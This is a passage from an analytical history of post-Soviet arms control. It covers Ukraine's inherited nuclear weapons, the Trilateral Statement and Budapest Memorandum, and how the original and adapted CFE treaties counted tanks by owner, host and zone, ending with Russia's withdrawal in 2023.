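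In practice the states reported their forces separately. DefenceTalk's *Updated Numbers Published Showing Strategic Arms Reductions* explains that the US State Department added up their figures itself to get a total for the former Soviet parties. Warheads could also stay in the count after they had left a country. An Arms Control Association table lists 526 warheads for Ukraine and includes a Russian missile first deployed in 1997, so it dates from after Ukraine sent its last warhead to Russia in 1996. Ukraine still had some silos and bombers to destroy, and START counted those as armed.

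### Ukraine's claim to own the weapons

The Rada declared Ukraine the owner of all Soviet property on its territory soon after independence, and opposition politicians argued that this included nuclear weapons. The government took up the argument after quarrels with Russia over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. In December 1992 the foreign ministry told embassies in Kyiv that all four successor states had had an "undeniable" right to become nuclear states, and that Ukraine had chosen to place its forces under the Commonwealth's command. In July 1993 the Rada voted 226 to 15 to endorse the claim to ownership.

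Ukraine did not claim that it could use the weapons. Sinovets and Budjeryn find that Kravchuk and the foreign ministry took ownership to mean a right to compensation and security guarantees in return for disarming. Some deputies went further, and a few ministers spoke of Ukraine as a temporary nuclear state. Deputies also argued that Ukraine could not promise to destroy missiles and warheads it did not own. This argument was weak because a country can agree to clear its territory of another state's weapons, which is all the letters required.

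Russia replied that the NPT has only two kinds of members, nuclear and non-nuclear states. Ukraine could not join as a non-nuclear state if it owned nuclear weapons, even with a promise to give them up later, and the treaty offered it no other way in. Russia insisted that the warheads had to go to Russia, but it soon accepted that the missiles, bombers and silos were in practice Ukrainian, which saved Russia the cost of destroying them.

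American officials mostly agreed with Russia about the NPT but avoided the word "ownership", which they thought led to sterile arguments. They negotiated directly with Ukraine over the missiles and bombers. They also accepted that Ukraine was entitled to the value of the highly enriched uranium in the warheads, since Russia could dilute it into fuel for power stations. This allowed Ukraine to be paid without Russia or the United States having to call the warheads Ukrainian. Dividing the property rights did more to settle the dispute than any ruling on who had inherited the weapons could have.

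### The Trilateral Statement

In September 1993, at Massandra in Crimea, the Russian and Ukrainian presidents, Yeltsin and Kravchuk, agreed between themselves that Ukraine would send all the warheads to Russia within two years of the Rada's approval of START and receive reactor fuel in return. The deal collapsed almost at once amid criticism in Kyiv and a dispute over whether a Ukrainian adviser had deleted the word "all" from the text. The United States, which had already joined one three-way meeting, then took a leading part in the negotiations.

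Presidents Bill Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send its strategic warheads to Russia for dismantling. Russia would supply Ukraine with nuclear fuel containing as much uranium as the warheads would yield, less an amount to cover the cost of conversion. The United States would pay at least $175 million towards dismantling, and Ukraine would get security assurances once it joined the NPT.

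Warheads and fuel were to move at the same time, so neither side had to hand over everything first and trust the other to follow. Under the annex to the *Trilateral Statement* (National Security Archive, 1994), Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months, while Ukraine sent at least 200 warheads. Ukrainian observers would watch the warheads being dismantled. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to get the shipments started.

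The presidents put two further promises in private letters. Kravchuk agreed to send the last warhead by 1 June 1996, years before START required it, but did not want the Rada to know the date. Yeltsin agreed to compensate Ukraine for the tactical warheads too, and kept this secret because other former republics might have asked for the same. The two governments later agreed to write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukrainian debt.

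### Budapest and the last removals

START could not take effect until all five states had ratified it, and Russia had added a condition that the three hosts must first join the NPT. Belarus joined in 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994. Ukraine, the only host yet to join, could still delay a treaty between the two largest nuclear powers, and that leverage was probably worth more to it than any military use of the missiles.

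The Rada approved START without its earlier conditions in February 1994, and on 16 November it voted 301 to 8 to join the NPT. But the NPT resolution described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons. American and British lawyers thought they could accept this, but Russian lawyers did not. Diplomats worked on a solution into the early hours of 5 December. When President Leonid Kuchma, Kravchuk's successor, handed over the resolution in Budapest that morning, he attached a diplomatic note saying that Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear state. START came into force at the same ceremony.

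The United States, Russia and Britain also signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. Ukraine had wanted a treaty with guarantees, but American officials offered "assurances" because a guarantee might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine. The assurances mostly repeated promises they had already made elsewhere. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for "guarantee" and "assurance", so during the talks on the Trilateral Statement the Americans had stated for the record that they meant the weaker term. Russia broke the memorandum by seizing Crimea in 2014 and again by invading in 2022, but the text did not oblige the other signatories to fight.

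The disarmament went smoothly. The last two trains carrying warheads left Ukraine on 31 May 1996, a day before the secret deadline, and Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in October 2001. By then all the remaining jointly counted weapons were in Russia, so the later New START treaty needed only two parties.

Belarus was one of the Soviet Union's successors to the INF Treaty. After the United States and Russia abandoned the treaty in 2019, President Lukashenko announced that Belarus would continue to observe it (Ivanova 2026). He has since agreed to host Russia's Oreshnik, a missile in the range that the treaty banned. If Belarus's promise covers only its own missiles, hosting a Russian one does not break it.

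### Whether Ukraine ever had a usable deterrent

In 1993 the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Ukraine needed nuclear weapons to deter Russia and would keep them. Steven Miller of Harvard argued the opposite in the same issue. Sinovets and Budjeryn write that after someone distributed both articles in Ukraine's parliament, deputies asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's. Russia's 2022 invasion has made Mearsheimer's view more popular.

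Recent scholarship gives this view some support. Ukraine had custody of the warheads, as Budjeryn now accepts, and its factories had built many of the Soviet Union's missiles. In Pifer and colleagues, Polina Sinovets questions whether the tactical weapons had electronic locks, because a Russian general responsible for nuclear warheads said that not all Russian forces had such locks until 1993. If the weapons in Ukraine had none, Ukraine may briefly have had thousands of weapons that a local commander could have used. But Ukraine's leaders had little control over these weapons. Sinovets notes that Ukraine's defence ministry, then under heavy Russian influence, resumed the transfers without the civilian leadership's consent.

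The evidence on the strategic weapons is more one-sided. Ukraine lacked the launch codes, and Russia had disabled the warheads in storage. Soon after independence, officers of the missile army told Ukrainian officials what an independent force would require. The warheads would last 10 to 15 years at most, and many would expire by the late 1990s. Ukraine had no test site and no supply of tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion and decays within years. The officials expected such a force to cost billions of dollars while the economy was shrinking fast. They kept the review quiet, perhaps because publishing it would have weakened Ukraine's position in the talks.

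Budjeryn adds that Ukraine could not enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and so could not have replaced old warheads. That conclusion may be too strong, because the uranium and plutonium in a warhead last far longer than its other parts. Ukraine had enough of these materials to keep a small force if its engineers had learned to rebuild the other parts. Sinovets suspects that Kravchuk saw this possibility when he asked the United States to pay for a dismantling plant in Ukraine.

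*Nuclear Weapons and Ukraine* argues that the weapons were in Ukraine "by imposition, not by invitation" and that keeping them would have crippled the new state. The first point concerns who owned the weapons and does not show whether Ukraine could have used them. The second is more persuasive, because Ukraine would have needed years to make the weapons work, and during that time it would have lost Western aid and faced a hostile Russia.

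On this evidence Ukraine had no usable strategic deterrent between 1991 and 1996, though it might have built a small one by about the end of the decade. Yuriy Kostenko, who led the Rada's pro-nuclear group, thought that even weapons Ukraine could not fire made the country safer. They may have made Russia more cautious, but they also gave it a reason to act before Ukraine learned to fire them. When Ukraine suspended the transfer of tactical weapons in 1992, Russian officials warned that those still in Ukraine might be destroyed there.

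## The 1990 CFE treaty: counting by owner inside an alliance limit

The Soviet Union also left tanks, guns and aircraft to its successors, which divided these much faster than they settled what to do with the missiles. The CFE treaty on conventional forces, which 22 states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, helped because it already gave each country its own limit. Stationing was a bigger problem for this treaty than for START, because the Soviet Union and several NATO members kept large armies in Germany. The negotiators counted each tank against its owner, then capped how much equipment each alliance could have in total and in each part of Europe. They set almost no limits on how much could be on a single host state's soil.

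### Equal limits for two groups of states

The treaty covers five categories of equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals. It puts the 16 NATO members in one group and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact in the other, and limits each group to the same totals. The last three columns below show the "maximum levels for holdings" that three of the states declared in 1990, as listed in FAS's *Article VI*, part of the US government's commentary on the treaty.

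| | Each group | Cap for any one state | United States | Germany | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 4,006 | 4,166 | 13,150 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 5,372 | 3,446 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 2,492 | 2,705 | 13,175 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 784 | 900 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 518 | 306 | 1,500 |

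The equal limits required the eastern group to cut more tanks than NATO. According to *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991), the eastern group had to go from 31,713 tanks to 20,000, and NATO from 24,366 to 19,142. NATO's starting figure included the tanks of East Germany, which had changed groups when Germany unified in October 1990.

The treaty caps any one state at about a third of the two groups' combined limit. In practice the cap would restrict only the Soviet Union, according to the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991) to the US Senate. The Soviet Union and its allies had already agreed on a slightly lower figure, 13,150 tanks.

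If the treaty had set only group totals, one extra Greek tank could have put all 16 Western states in breach. Each group therefore divided its total among its members, and Article VII makes each state responsible only for its own maximum level. For the same reason, the negotiators moved the combined total of 40,000 tanks to the preamble as an objective. If that total had been binding, a single tank over it would have put all 22 parties in breach.

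A state could raise its level on 90 days' notice, but if its group had no room left, another member had to lower its own level to match. It was not enough for that member to hold fewer weapons than its level allowed. The eastern group had no room left for tanks from the start, because its members' levels added up to exactly the group's limit of 20,000.

The treaty also limits how many tanks, armoured vehicles and guns each group may keep in different parts of Europe. The zones are nested, so each contains the one before it. For tanks in active units, each group's limits are:

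- 7,500 in the centre, which consists of Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary
- 10,300 in the centre plus Britain, France, Denmark, Italy and four western Soviet military districts
- 11,800 in all of that plus Spain, Portugal and two more Soviet districts
- 16,500 in the whole treaty area

The 4,700 difference between the last two figures was a separate limit for the flanks, which included Norway and the Leningrad district in the north and Turkey and the Caucasus in the south. Each group could keep another 3,500 tanks in fenced storage sites. Aircraft and helicopters had no zone limits because they move too easily for anyone to enforce such limits, according to the commentary in FAS's *Article III*.

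### One American tank in Germany

Suppose the US Army has a tank in an active unit in Bavaria. It counts toward the US limit of 4,006 tanks in the treaty area, but not toward Germany's limit of 4,166. It also counts toward the Western group's limits of 20,000 tanks overall and 16,500 in active units, and toward the group's limits of 7,500, 10,300 and 11,800 for the three inner zones. These counts change as follows if the United States moves the tank or gives it away.

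| What happens to the tank | US level | Western group total | Western tanks in the centre | German level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to Belgium | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Moves to Britain | No change | No change | One fewer | No change |
| Goes into a storage site in Germany | No change | No change | One fewer | No change |
| Goes home to Texas | One fewer | One fewer | One fewer | No change |
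| Joins the German army | One fewer | No change | No change | One more |

This system protected Germany's neighbours better than a plain owner rule would have, because NATO could keep no more than 7,500 active tanks in the central zone, whoever owned them. The treaty in effect applied a host rule to a region. But NATO could have put all 7,500 in Germany, or all in Belgium, if the host had agreed.

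Only one rule counted tanks by the country that received them. A group could temporarily exceed its flank limit by 459 tanks, but no single country could receive more than 153 of them. American officials saw this as a restraint on Soviet forces. The treaty does not define how long "temporary" may last.

The CFE treaty allows transfers to allies, like the one in the last row of the table, and NATO planned many of them. The United States had 5,904 tanks in the area in 1990, 1,898 over its limit. It could not comply by shipping the surplus home, but it could destroy tanks or pass them to allies with older ones. Turkey arranged to take 1,050 tanks from the United States and Germany. It was already 28 over its own limit, so it would have had to scrap 1,078 old tanks to make room. Because the recipients had limits too, the transfers could modernise NATO's tanks without pushing the alliance over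 its total limit.

### The abandoned limit on stationed forces

NATO originally wanted a separate limit on forces stationed outside their own country as well, and proposed one when the talks opened in Vienna in March 1989, according to FAS's *CFE Chronology*. In May the Warsaw Pact proposed to allow each alliance 350,000 troops on foreign soil. A few days later President George H. W. Bush suggested about 275,000 each for the United States and the Soviet Union. The White House calculated that the Soviet Union would have to withdraw about 325,000 troops from Eastern Europe, while the United States would cut its stationed combat forces by 20 per cent. Both would demobilise the troops they withdrew. This condition mattered because a Soviet division sent home from Poland would still be in Europe, while an American one would be across the Atlantic.

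In February 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in Ottawa to limit their troops in central Europe to 195,000 each, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard 1990). By September Secretary of State James Baker said that efforts to limit American and Soviet troops "have been overtaken by events". Germany was about to unify, and Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe anyway.

The treaty still defines "stationed conventional armed forces" but sets no separate limit on them. NATO probably had little reason to insist on one, because once the Soviet army had gone home, it would have restricted mainly the forces of the United States and its allies in Germany. In 1992, 29 states agreed on national limits for troop numbers, so an American soldier in Germany counted as American, just as an American tank did.

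### What a host could refuse

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1990) did give host states a veto. Article IV(5) lets a group fill its zones as it likes, provided that no state stations forces in another "without the agreement of that State Party". The American commentary treats this as restating customary international law and gives the example that Soviet forces would need Hungary's permission to be stationed there. Hungary and Poland also insisted on a line in the preamble recognising each state's right "to be or not to be a party to treaties of alliance".

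Unlike a numerical limit, the consent clause leaves the number of foreign tanks to the host, which can refuse them all or accept thousands. Its neighbours have no say as long as the zone limits are met. The clause also sets no deadline for foreign forces to leave if the host withdraws its consent.

### Exemptions and the Soviet naval divisions

Besides tanks in factories, museums and short transit, Article III exempts equipment that is:

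- used only for research and development
- out of service and awaiting disposal
- awaiting export
- in the hands of internal security forces, if it is an armoured combat vehicle or a multi-purpose helicopter

These exemptions apply whether the equipment is at home or abroad. A state may use them only in line with its normal practice. In the commentary's example, a country that had always kept about 50 tanks for research could not suddenly claim the exemption for 500.

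The Soviet Union soon claimed an exemption that was not on the list. It had transferred three motorised rifle divisions to its navy, and argued that the treaty did not count the tanks of naval infantry and coastal defence units. The other 21 signatories disagreed, and the dispute delayed ratification for months. In June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to keep its total holdings, including those units, within the treaty's limits. A rule that counts weapons by owner therefore has to cover every branch of the owner's government, or a state can lower its count by moving tanks from one ministry or service to another.

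The Soviet Union had also moved 57,300 pieces of equipment east of the Urals before the signing. The treaty did not count anything there, so the move was within its terms. After complaints, the Soviet government promised to destroy at least 14,500 of those pieces.

### Inspecting an ally's base

Because the host countries were parties to the CFE treaty, it did not need separate agreements like those the INF Treaty had required with countries that hosted missiles. If Soviet inspectors visited an American tank brigade in Germany, American officers took on the rights and duties of the inspected state. They led the escort team and could declare parts of the site sensitive. Germany also supplied escorts, unless the two allies agreed otherwise, and on a shared base each country was responsible for its own equipment. Inspectors could not enter a building that American forces used unless an American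 was on the escort team.

The United States and Canada had no territory in the treaty area, so they took part in these inspections only as stationing states. Soviet inspectors could count American tanks in Bavaria but not in Texas, while American inspectors could visit bases throughout the western Soviet Union.

Each state had to accept a limited number of inspections, based on how many "objects of verification" it had, mainly units, depots and airfields with limited equipment. The United States declared 169 of these in Europe and Germany 470. For the first 120 days the quota was 20 per cent, which meant 33 inspections for the United States and 94 for Germany. It depended on the type of inspection whose quota an inspector used up:

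- **Declared sites.** An inspection of an American unit in Germany counted against the American quota, because the United States owned the equipment.
- **Challenge inspections.** Inspectors could also ask to search an undeclared area of up to 65 square kilometres. This counted against Germany's quota, even if the area contained an American depot.

The treaty thus used an owner rule for known forces and a host rule for places where someone might have hidden them. That makes sense, because nobody can count an inspection against the owner of equipment that may not exist. The host could refuse a challenge inspection if it gave reasonable assurance that the area held no limited equipment, and the United States could deny access to its own buildings there.

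In an example from FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, Germany has 300 objects of its own and four allies have 50 each on its soil, for a total of 500. In the first 120 days, Germany must allow up to 100 inspections of declared sites on its territory. No more than ten of these may be of any one ally's forces, so the Soviet Union could not use all its inspections on American forces.

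Hosting allies' forces also meant more inspections for the host, which the example leaves out. In this period a state had to accept challenge inspections equal to 15 per cent of the declared-site inspections due on its territory. Germany would have faced nine challenge inspections for its own forces alone, but its allies' forces raised the number to 15, all counted against Germany.

### After the Warsaw Pact

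The Warsaw Pact ended as a military alliance on 31 March 1991, before the treaty entered into force. The limits survived because the negotiators had defined the two groups by listing their member states, and neither alliance was a party to the treaty. But the countries in the eastern group no longer planned to fight on the same side.

Soviet withdrawals raised the first difficulty. A tank moved from Hungary to Ukraine still counted as Soviet, so the move could not put the Soviet Union over its national limit, as it might have under a host rule. But the tank did move from the central zone into the next one. The eastern group was limited to 10,300 active tanks in the two zones together, and 7,500 in the centre. If unused allowance in the centre had lapsed, the group could have had only the difference, 2,800, in the four western Soviet districts. Soviet negotiators therefore insisted on Article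 IV(6), which lets a group use that allowance in the next zone out. Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary had levels totalling 4,000 tanks, which left about 6,300 for the Soviet Union. Koulik and Kokoski put the figure at 6,260 after a complete withdrawal.

The Soviet Union then broke up. On 15 May 1992, in Tashkent, the successor states with territory in the treaty area divided the Soviet limits. Russia received 6,400 of the 13,150 tanks, Ukraine 4,080 and Belarus 1,800, while Moldova, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia shared the other 870. Eight days later, in Lisbon, four successor states kept START's limit undivided. Tanks were easier to divide because no treaty barred new countries from owning them. The CFE treaty also already had national levels, so the successors only had to replace the Soviet entry with several.

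The Soviet breakup turned some Russian units into stationed forces without their moving. A Russian tank in Moldova now counted against Russia, and Russia needed Moldova's agreement to keep it there. The inspection rules fitted the new situation badly. A state could inspect another member of its own group no more than five times a year, but Ukraine and Poland had far more interest in inspecting Russian bases than the negotiators had expected.

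Russia in turn complained about the flank limits, which restricted its forces in the Caucasus. In September 1993 it asked the other parties to suspend them. They refused, but after more than two years of talks agreed to shrink the flank zone. According to USINFO, a US government information service, one condition that any solution had to meet was the host's right to consent to foreign forces.

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in March 1999 but stayed in the eastern group, so the two groups' limits no longer corresponded to two opposing armies. A Polish tank still counted toward the same total as a Russian one. If the United States had stationed tanks in Poland, they would have counted toward the Western limit for the centre, while Polish tanks beside them counted toward the eastern limit.

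The treaty provided for a conference if a state wanted to change groups, but the enlarged alliance's combined entitlement exceeded the limit for one group. The Arms Control Association's *NATO Entitlements, Holdings and Proposed National Ceilings (NCs)* (2000) puts that entitlement at 22,664 tanks, 19,142 for the old members and 3,522 for the three new ones. If the three had joined the Western group, NATO members would have had to give up the right to 2,664 tanks to meet the limit of 20,000. They could have done so without reducing their combined holdings, since all 19 together had only 16,540 tanks at the start of 1999.

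Russia argued that enlarging NATO without updating the treaty would violate it. In November 1999 the parties signed an adapted version that replaced the groups with national and territorial ceilings. It never took effect, so on paper Poland's tanks stayed in Russia's group until Russia left the treaty in 2023.

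## The adapted CFE treaty: one ceiling for the owner, another for the host

Thirty states signed the adapted CFE treaty in Istanbul on 19 November 1999, but it never took effect. It would have counted each tank against two ceilings, one for the state that owns it and one for the state where it is located. It dealt with stationed forces more fully than any earlier treaty had.

### The two ceilings

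In the text published by the OSCE, a European security organisation, Article IV gives each state a national ceiling in all five categories of equipment. This limits what the state owns anywhere in the treaty area, at home or in an ally's country. Article V adds a territorial ceiling for each state with land in the area, which limits the total number of tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces in that state, including foreign ones. A state's national ceiling cannot exceed its territorial one, so every state has room at home for all the ground equipment it may own.

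*The Adaptation of the CFE Treaty*, by Dunay and Zellner, traces the design mainly to German proposals. Germany wanted to tie heavy equipment more closely to particular places, so that no state or alliance could mass forces anywhere in Europe. NATO adopted the idea and proposed it in February 1997.

Russia had initially wanted different rules, including a collective limit for NATO and a ban on stationing forces in any country that had hosted none in November 1995 (Zellner and Dunay 1998, *When the Past Meets the Future*). The ban would have kept NATO forces out of Poland while letting Russian forces stay in Georgia and Armenia. Russia later suggested limiting stationed forces to five per cent of a state's national ceiling, but dropped the idea, presumably because of its bases in the Caucasus. In January 1998 it also objected to counting its tanks abroad against the host as well as against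 Russia. These positions all suited a country that had forces on its neighbours' territory and wanted NATO to have none on its new members' territory.

The territorial ceiling binds both the host and the owner. The host must limit its own equipment plus any foreign equipment that it "permits" on its territory. The owner must limit what it keeps in other countries, so that the total in each stays within that country's ceiling. If Germany let in too many American tanks, both countries would be in breach. If a state sent tanks into a neighbour without permission and pushed the total over the ceiling, only that state would be in breach, because the neighbour's obligation covers only the foreign equipment it permits.

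The national ceiling has a different weakness, which is that it works only if some state admits to owning the equipment. In 1999 about 300 tanks of unclear status were in Nagorno-Karabakh, the region that Armenia and Azerbaijan were fighting over. Each country had a ceiling of 220 tanks, so neither could have claimed them all without exceeding it. Article IV requires some party to account for and control every limited item in the area, and it lets any other party raise the matter if a state cannot exercise its authority, but it provides no way to decide whose tanks they are.

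### Why aircraft have no territorial ceiling

Aircraft and helicopters count only against their owner's ceiling. Russia repeatedly asked for territorial limits on them too, and NATO refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty and the Adapted CFE*.

The United States argued for leaving aircraft out of the 1990 zone limits because they move too easily. That argument applies even more to limits on single countries. A fighter squadron can fly from Germany to Poland in about an hour and leave again before an inspector arrives, so a country could go over its ceiling and back under it several times in a day. A tank battalion needs trains or heavy transporters, which gives satellites time to spot the move.

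Both sides probably had military reasons as well. Aircraft are the quickest way for NATO to reinforce a new member, and the alliance fought its spring 1999 war against Yugoslavia almost entirely from the air. Russia therefore had good reason to worry about the omission. The United States could move 100 fighters from Germany to Poland without changing any country's count under the adapted treaty.

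### Moving 100 American tanks from Germany to Poland

Germany's national ceiling is 3,444 tanks and its territorial ceiling is 4,704. If it kept its full allowance at home, its allies could station 1,260 there. The United States has no territory in the treaty area, so it has only a national ceiling, of 1,812 tanks. It could put all of them in Germany only if Germany and its other allies together kept no more than 2,892 there.

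In seven NATO countries, the territorial ceiling for tanks is higher than the national ceiling. The clearest case is Luxembourg, which may own no tanks but may host 143. The differences add up to 2,532 tanks across the seven countries, so NATO had left enough room in Western Europe for all 1,889 tanks that the United States and Canada may own between them.

Poland's national and territorial ceilings are both 1,730. *The Adapted CFE Treaty and the Admission of the Baltic States* (Lachowski 2002) counts 19 states that set their territorial ceilings for ground equipment equal to their national ones, including all the former Warsaw Pact members. This reassured Russia that NATO's enlargement would not simply add Western tanks to those already in Eastern Europe.

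Suppose the United States has 1,000 tanks in Germany, Germany has 3,000 of its own at home, and Poland has 1,600. The United States then moves 100 of its tanks to Poland.

| Account | Ceiling | Tanks before | Tanks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national | 1,812 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| German national | 3,444 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| German territorial | 4,704 | 4,000 | 3,900 |
| Polish national | 1,730 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
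| Polish territorial | 1,730 | 1,600 | 1,700 |

Only the two territorial accounts change. Under the 1990 treaty no account would have changed, because both countries were in the central zone.

The 100 tanks fit because Poland owns fewer tanks than it is allowed. If it had 1,650 of its own, the extra 100 would bring the total to 1,750, which is 20 too many, and both Poland and the United States would be in breach. If it had the full 1,730, it could not permanently host any foreign tanks.

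Lachowski writes that a country in this position must lower its national limits to host foreign equipment. Article V is more lenient, because it counts the tanks actually present. Poland could leave its national ceiling at 1,730 and keep fewer tanks. This matters because a state that has lowered its ceiling can raise it again only if another state gives up the same amount, whereas a state that has kept fewer tanks can buy more as soon as the foreign tanks leave.

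If the United States gave Poland the 100 tanks instead of stationing them there, the American national account would fall by 100 and the Polish one would rise to 1,700. The territorial accounts would be the same as in the table. A gift changes the national accounts and a move changes the territorial ones, so equipment is still counted after either, as long as it stays among the parties. But a tank sent to Lithuania, which was not a party, would disappear from both sets of accounts, because even the national ceilings apply only to equipment on the parties' territory.

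### How far a state could exceed its ceiling

NATO governments wanted to be able to reinforce an ally in a crisis, which a strict territorial ceiling would have made illegal. The treaty therefore lets states exceed their territorial ceilings in several cases.

| Case | Tanks allowed above the territorial ceiling | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary deployment | 153 | None |
| Exceptional temporary deployment | 459 (not in the flank states) | None |
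| Transit | No fixed number, but the ceiling at the destination still applies | 21 days in any one country, 42 in all |
| Peace operation under a UN or OSCE decision | No limit | Set by the decision |

Military exercises may exceed the territorial ceiling by the same numbers as temporary deployments. An exercise that exceeds it for more than 42 days counts as a temporary deployment. These exceptions apply only to the territorial ceiling, so an American tank on a peace operation in Poland would still count toward the American national ceiling.

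A brigade has roughly 153 tanks, and 459 is three times that. If a deployment exceeds a ceiling by more than 153 tanks, the parties must meet within seven days so that the host and the sender can explain the deployment. The meeting lasts up to 48 hours and has no power to order the tanks' withdrawal. The states involved must then report every two months until the excess ends.

The treaty does not define "temporary", and Dunay and Zellner write that the omission was deliberate. The United States had pressed for these exceptions with support from Britain, Spain and, to some extent, Poland. Germany feared they would undo the stability the new ceilings were meant to provide. The argument held up the talks for almost a year, and the American side largely won. In July 1998 a Russian admiral calculated that NATO could add 1,799 tanks in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic by using all the proposed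 exceptions together.

Russia accepted the exceptions in March 1999 in return for promises by Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic to lower their territorial ceilings by a total of 1,700 pieces of equipment. In its statement in the OSCE's *Final Act of the Conference of the States Parties to the Treaty* (1999), Poland promised to hold no more than 1,577 tanks by the end of 2001, 153 below its ceiling, and to lower the ceiling to match by the end of 2003 if its neighbours showed restraint. That gap would have left room for one foreign brigade until the ceiling came down. After that, Poland could have hosted a brigade only as a temporary deployment or by cutting its own forces further.

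These four states, along with Germany, Belarus and Ukraine, also promised not to raise their territorial ceilings. The treaty would otherwise have let a state raise its tank ceiling every five years by 20 per cent, but by no more than 150 tanks, if another state lowered its own. Dunay and Zellner estimate that the promises cancelled more than half of the extra flexibility. In the four countries, the promises ruled out about 1,140 of the roughly 2,380 tanks that exceptional deployments and higher ceilings could have added, slightly less than half.

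Dunay and Zellner complain that the exceptions were too numerous and sometimes contradictory, and that they undermined the ceilings. Their complaint is strongest on duration, because 459 tanks could stay in Poland for ten years as long as reports were filed every two months. The numerical limits are easier to defend, since two or three brigades could help protect Poland but could hardly invade Russia.

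### The consent rule

The 1990 treaty already required a host's agreement to foreign forces. The adapted treaty requires that this consent be explicit, given in advance, and still in effect. The host confirms it through the notifications sent to all parties. A UN Security Council resolution can take the place of consent.

Georgia, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Moldova had the most interest in this rule because they feared that the 1996 flank agreement would let Russia keep equipment in their countries without permission. NATO governments told them that they had misread the agreement. Whenever they raised the subject in the treaty's joint commission, Russia replied that it was a matter for the two countries concerned. Under the adapted treaty, stationing equipment without consent would have been a breach that any of the 30 parties could raise.

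The rule covers only the kinds of weapons the treaty limits, so a host that wanted foreign soldiers or ammunition removed would have to rely on general international law or a separate promise.

### The Istanbul commitments

Russia made two such promises in Istanbul, and the parties recorded both in the Final Act that they adopted along with the treaty.

Russia would cut its equipment in Georgia to no more than 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 pieces of artillery by the end of 2000. It would close its bases at Vaziani and Gudauta by 1 July 2001. The two countries would negotiate how long Russia could stay at two other bases, Batumi and Akhalkalaki.

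Russia promised to withdraw or destroy all its treaty-limited equipment in Moldova by the end of 2001. In the summit's general declaration, it also promised to remove its troops by the end of 2002. Moldova gave up its right to host even temporary deployments, because its constitution forbids foreign forces.

The numbers for Georgia are the treaty's limits for a basic temporary deployment, including 153 tanks. Georgia's national and territorial ceilings were both 220 tanks, so if it had hosted 153 Russian tanks permanently, it could have kept only 67 of its own. The two governments called the Russian presence temporary, which let Georgia keep its full allowance. The treaty allowed this even though the Russian bases were long established, because it set no time limit on temporary deployments.

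Russia kept some of these promises. According to Lachowski, it withdrew its equipment from Vaziani, and the OSCE confirmed in December 2001 that Russian equipment limited by the treaty had left Moldova. The status of Gudauta, in the breakaway region of Abkhazia, remained unclear. Russian troops and a large store of ammunition also remained in Trans-Dniester, a breakaway part of Moldova. Graef explains in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* that Russia signed an agreement with Georgia in March 2006 on withdrawing its forces, but the disputes over the breakaway regions continued.

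### Why NATO did not ratify

All 30 signatories had to ratify the adapted treaty before it could take effect, but only four did: Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Russia. Ukraine never deposited its ratification with the Netherlands, which kept the treaty's records.

NATO's first objection was that Russia, which was fighting in Chechnya, had far more equipment in the North Caucasus than it was allowed. The adapted treaty set separate territorial limits for parts of Russia, including a limit of 2,140 armoured combat vehicles in the flank area. Russia reported having 3,534 there in October 1999. By December 2001 it reported 2,044, and its tanks and artillery were also within the new limits.

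By then NATO was asking for more. Lachowski traces how its statements changed from calling for compliance with the treaty's limits in December 1999 to calling for "full" implementation, including the political commitments made in Istanbul. In March 2004 a British minister told Parliament that the allies would not ratify the treaty until Russia had met its commitments to Georgia and Moldova (Hansard 2004). NATO's summit that June formally linked ratification to those commitments, according to Civil Georgia's *NATO Urges Russia to Implement 1999 Commitments for Troop Withdrawal*.

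The delay in ratifying the adapted treaty also meant that no treaty limited how much equipment NATO could put in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, near St Petersburg. The three countries joined NATO in March 2004 but were not parties to the CFE treaty. The 1990 version had no provision for new members, and they could join the adapted version only once it was in force. In *Sub-Regional Arms Control for the Baltics*, Richter blames NATO for this gap. NATO kept no large ground forces there before Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but Russia still had a legitimate complaint about a gap that NATO could have helped to close by ratifying.

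### Suspension and withdrawal

In June 2007 Russia called for lower limits on NATO's equipment and for the adapted treaty to take effect, at least provisionally. The other parties did not agree to all of its demands. In July President Putin announced that Russia would suspend the 1990 treaty, and from 12 December Russia stopped sending detailed data and accepting inspections. When Russia and Georgia went to war in August 2008, NATO was still working on a package that would have combined progress on ratification with progress in Georgia and Moldova.

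The Obama administration tried again in 2010 and 2011, in talks that also included the six NATO members outside the treaty. The talks failed over the same two countries. NATO members then stopped applying the treaty to Russia but kept exchanging data and inspections with the other parties, including Belarus. Russia left the joint commission in March 2015.

Russia gave formal notice of withdrawal in June 2023, more than a year after invading Ukraine, and left on 7 November. NATO announced the same day that its members in the treaty would suspend it, which leaves it legally in existence. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025) says that the parties could in principle apply it again if Russia changed its conduct, and that Germany intends to keep to its national ceilings in the meantime. Those ceilings limit what Germany owns but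 not how many allied tanks it may host.

### Who was responsible

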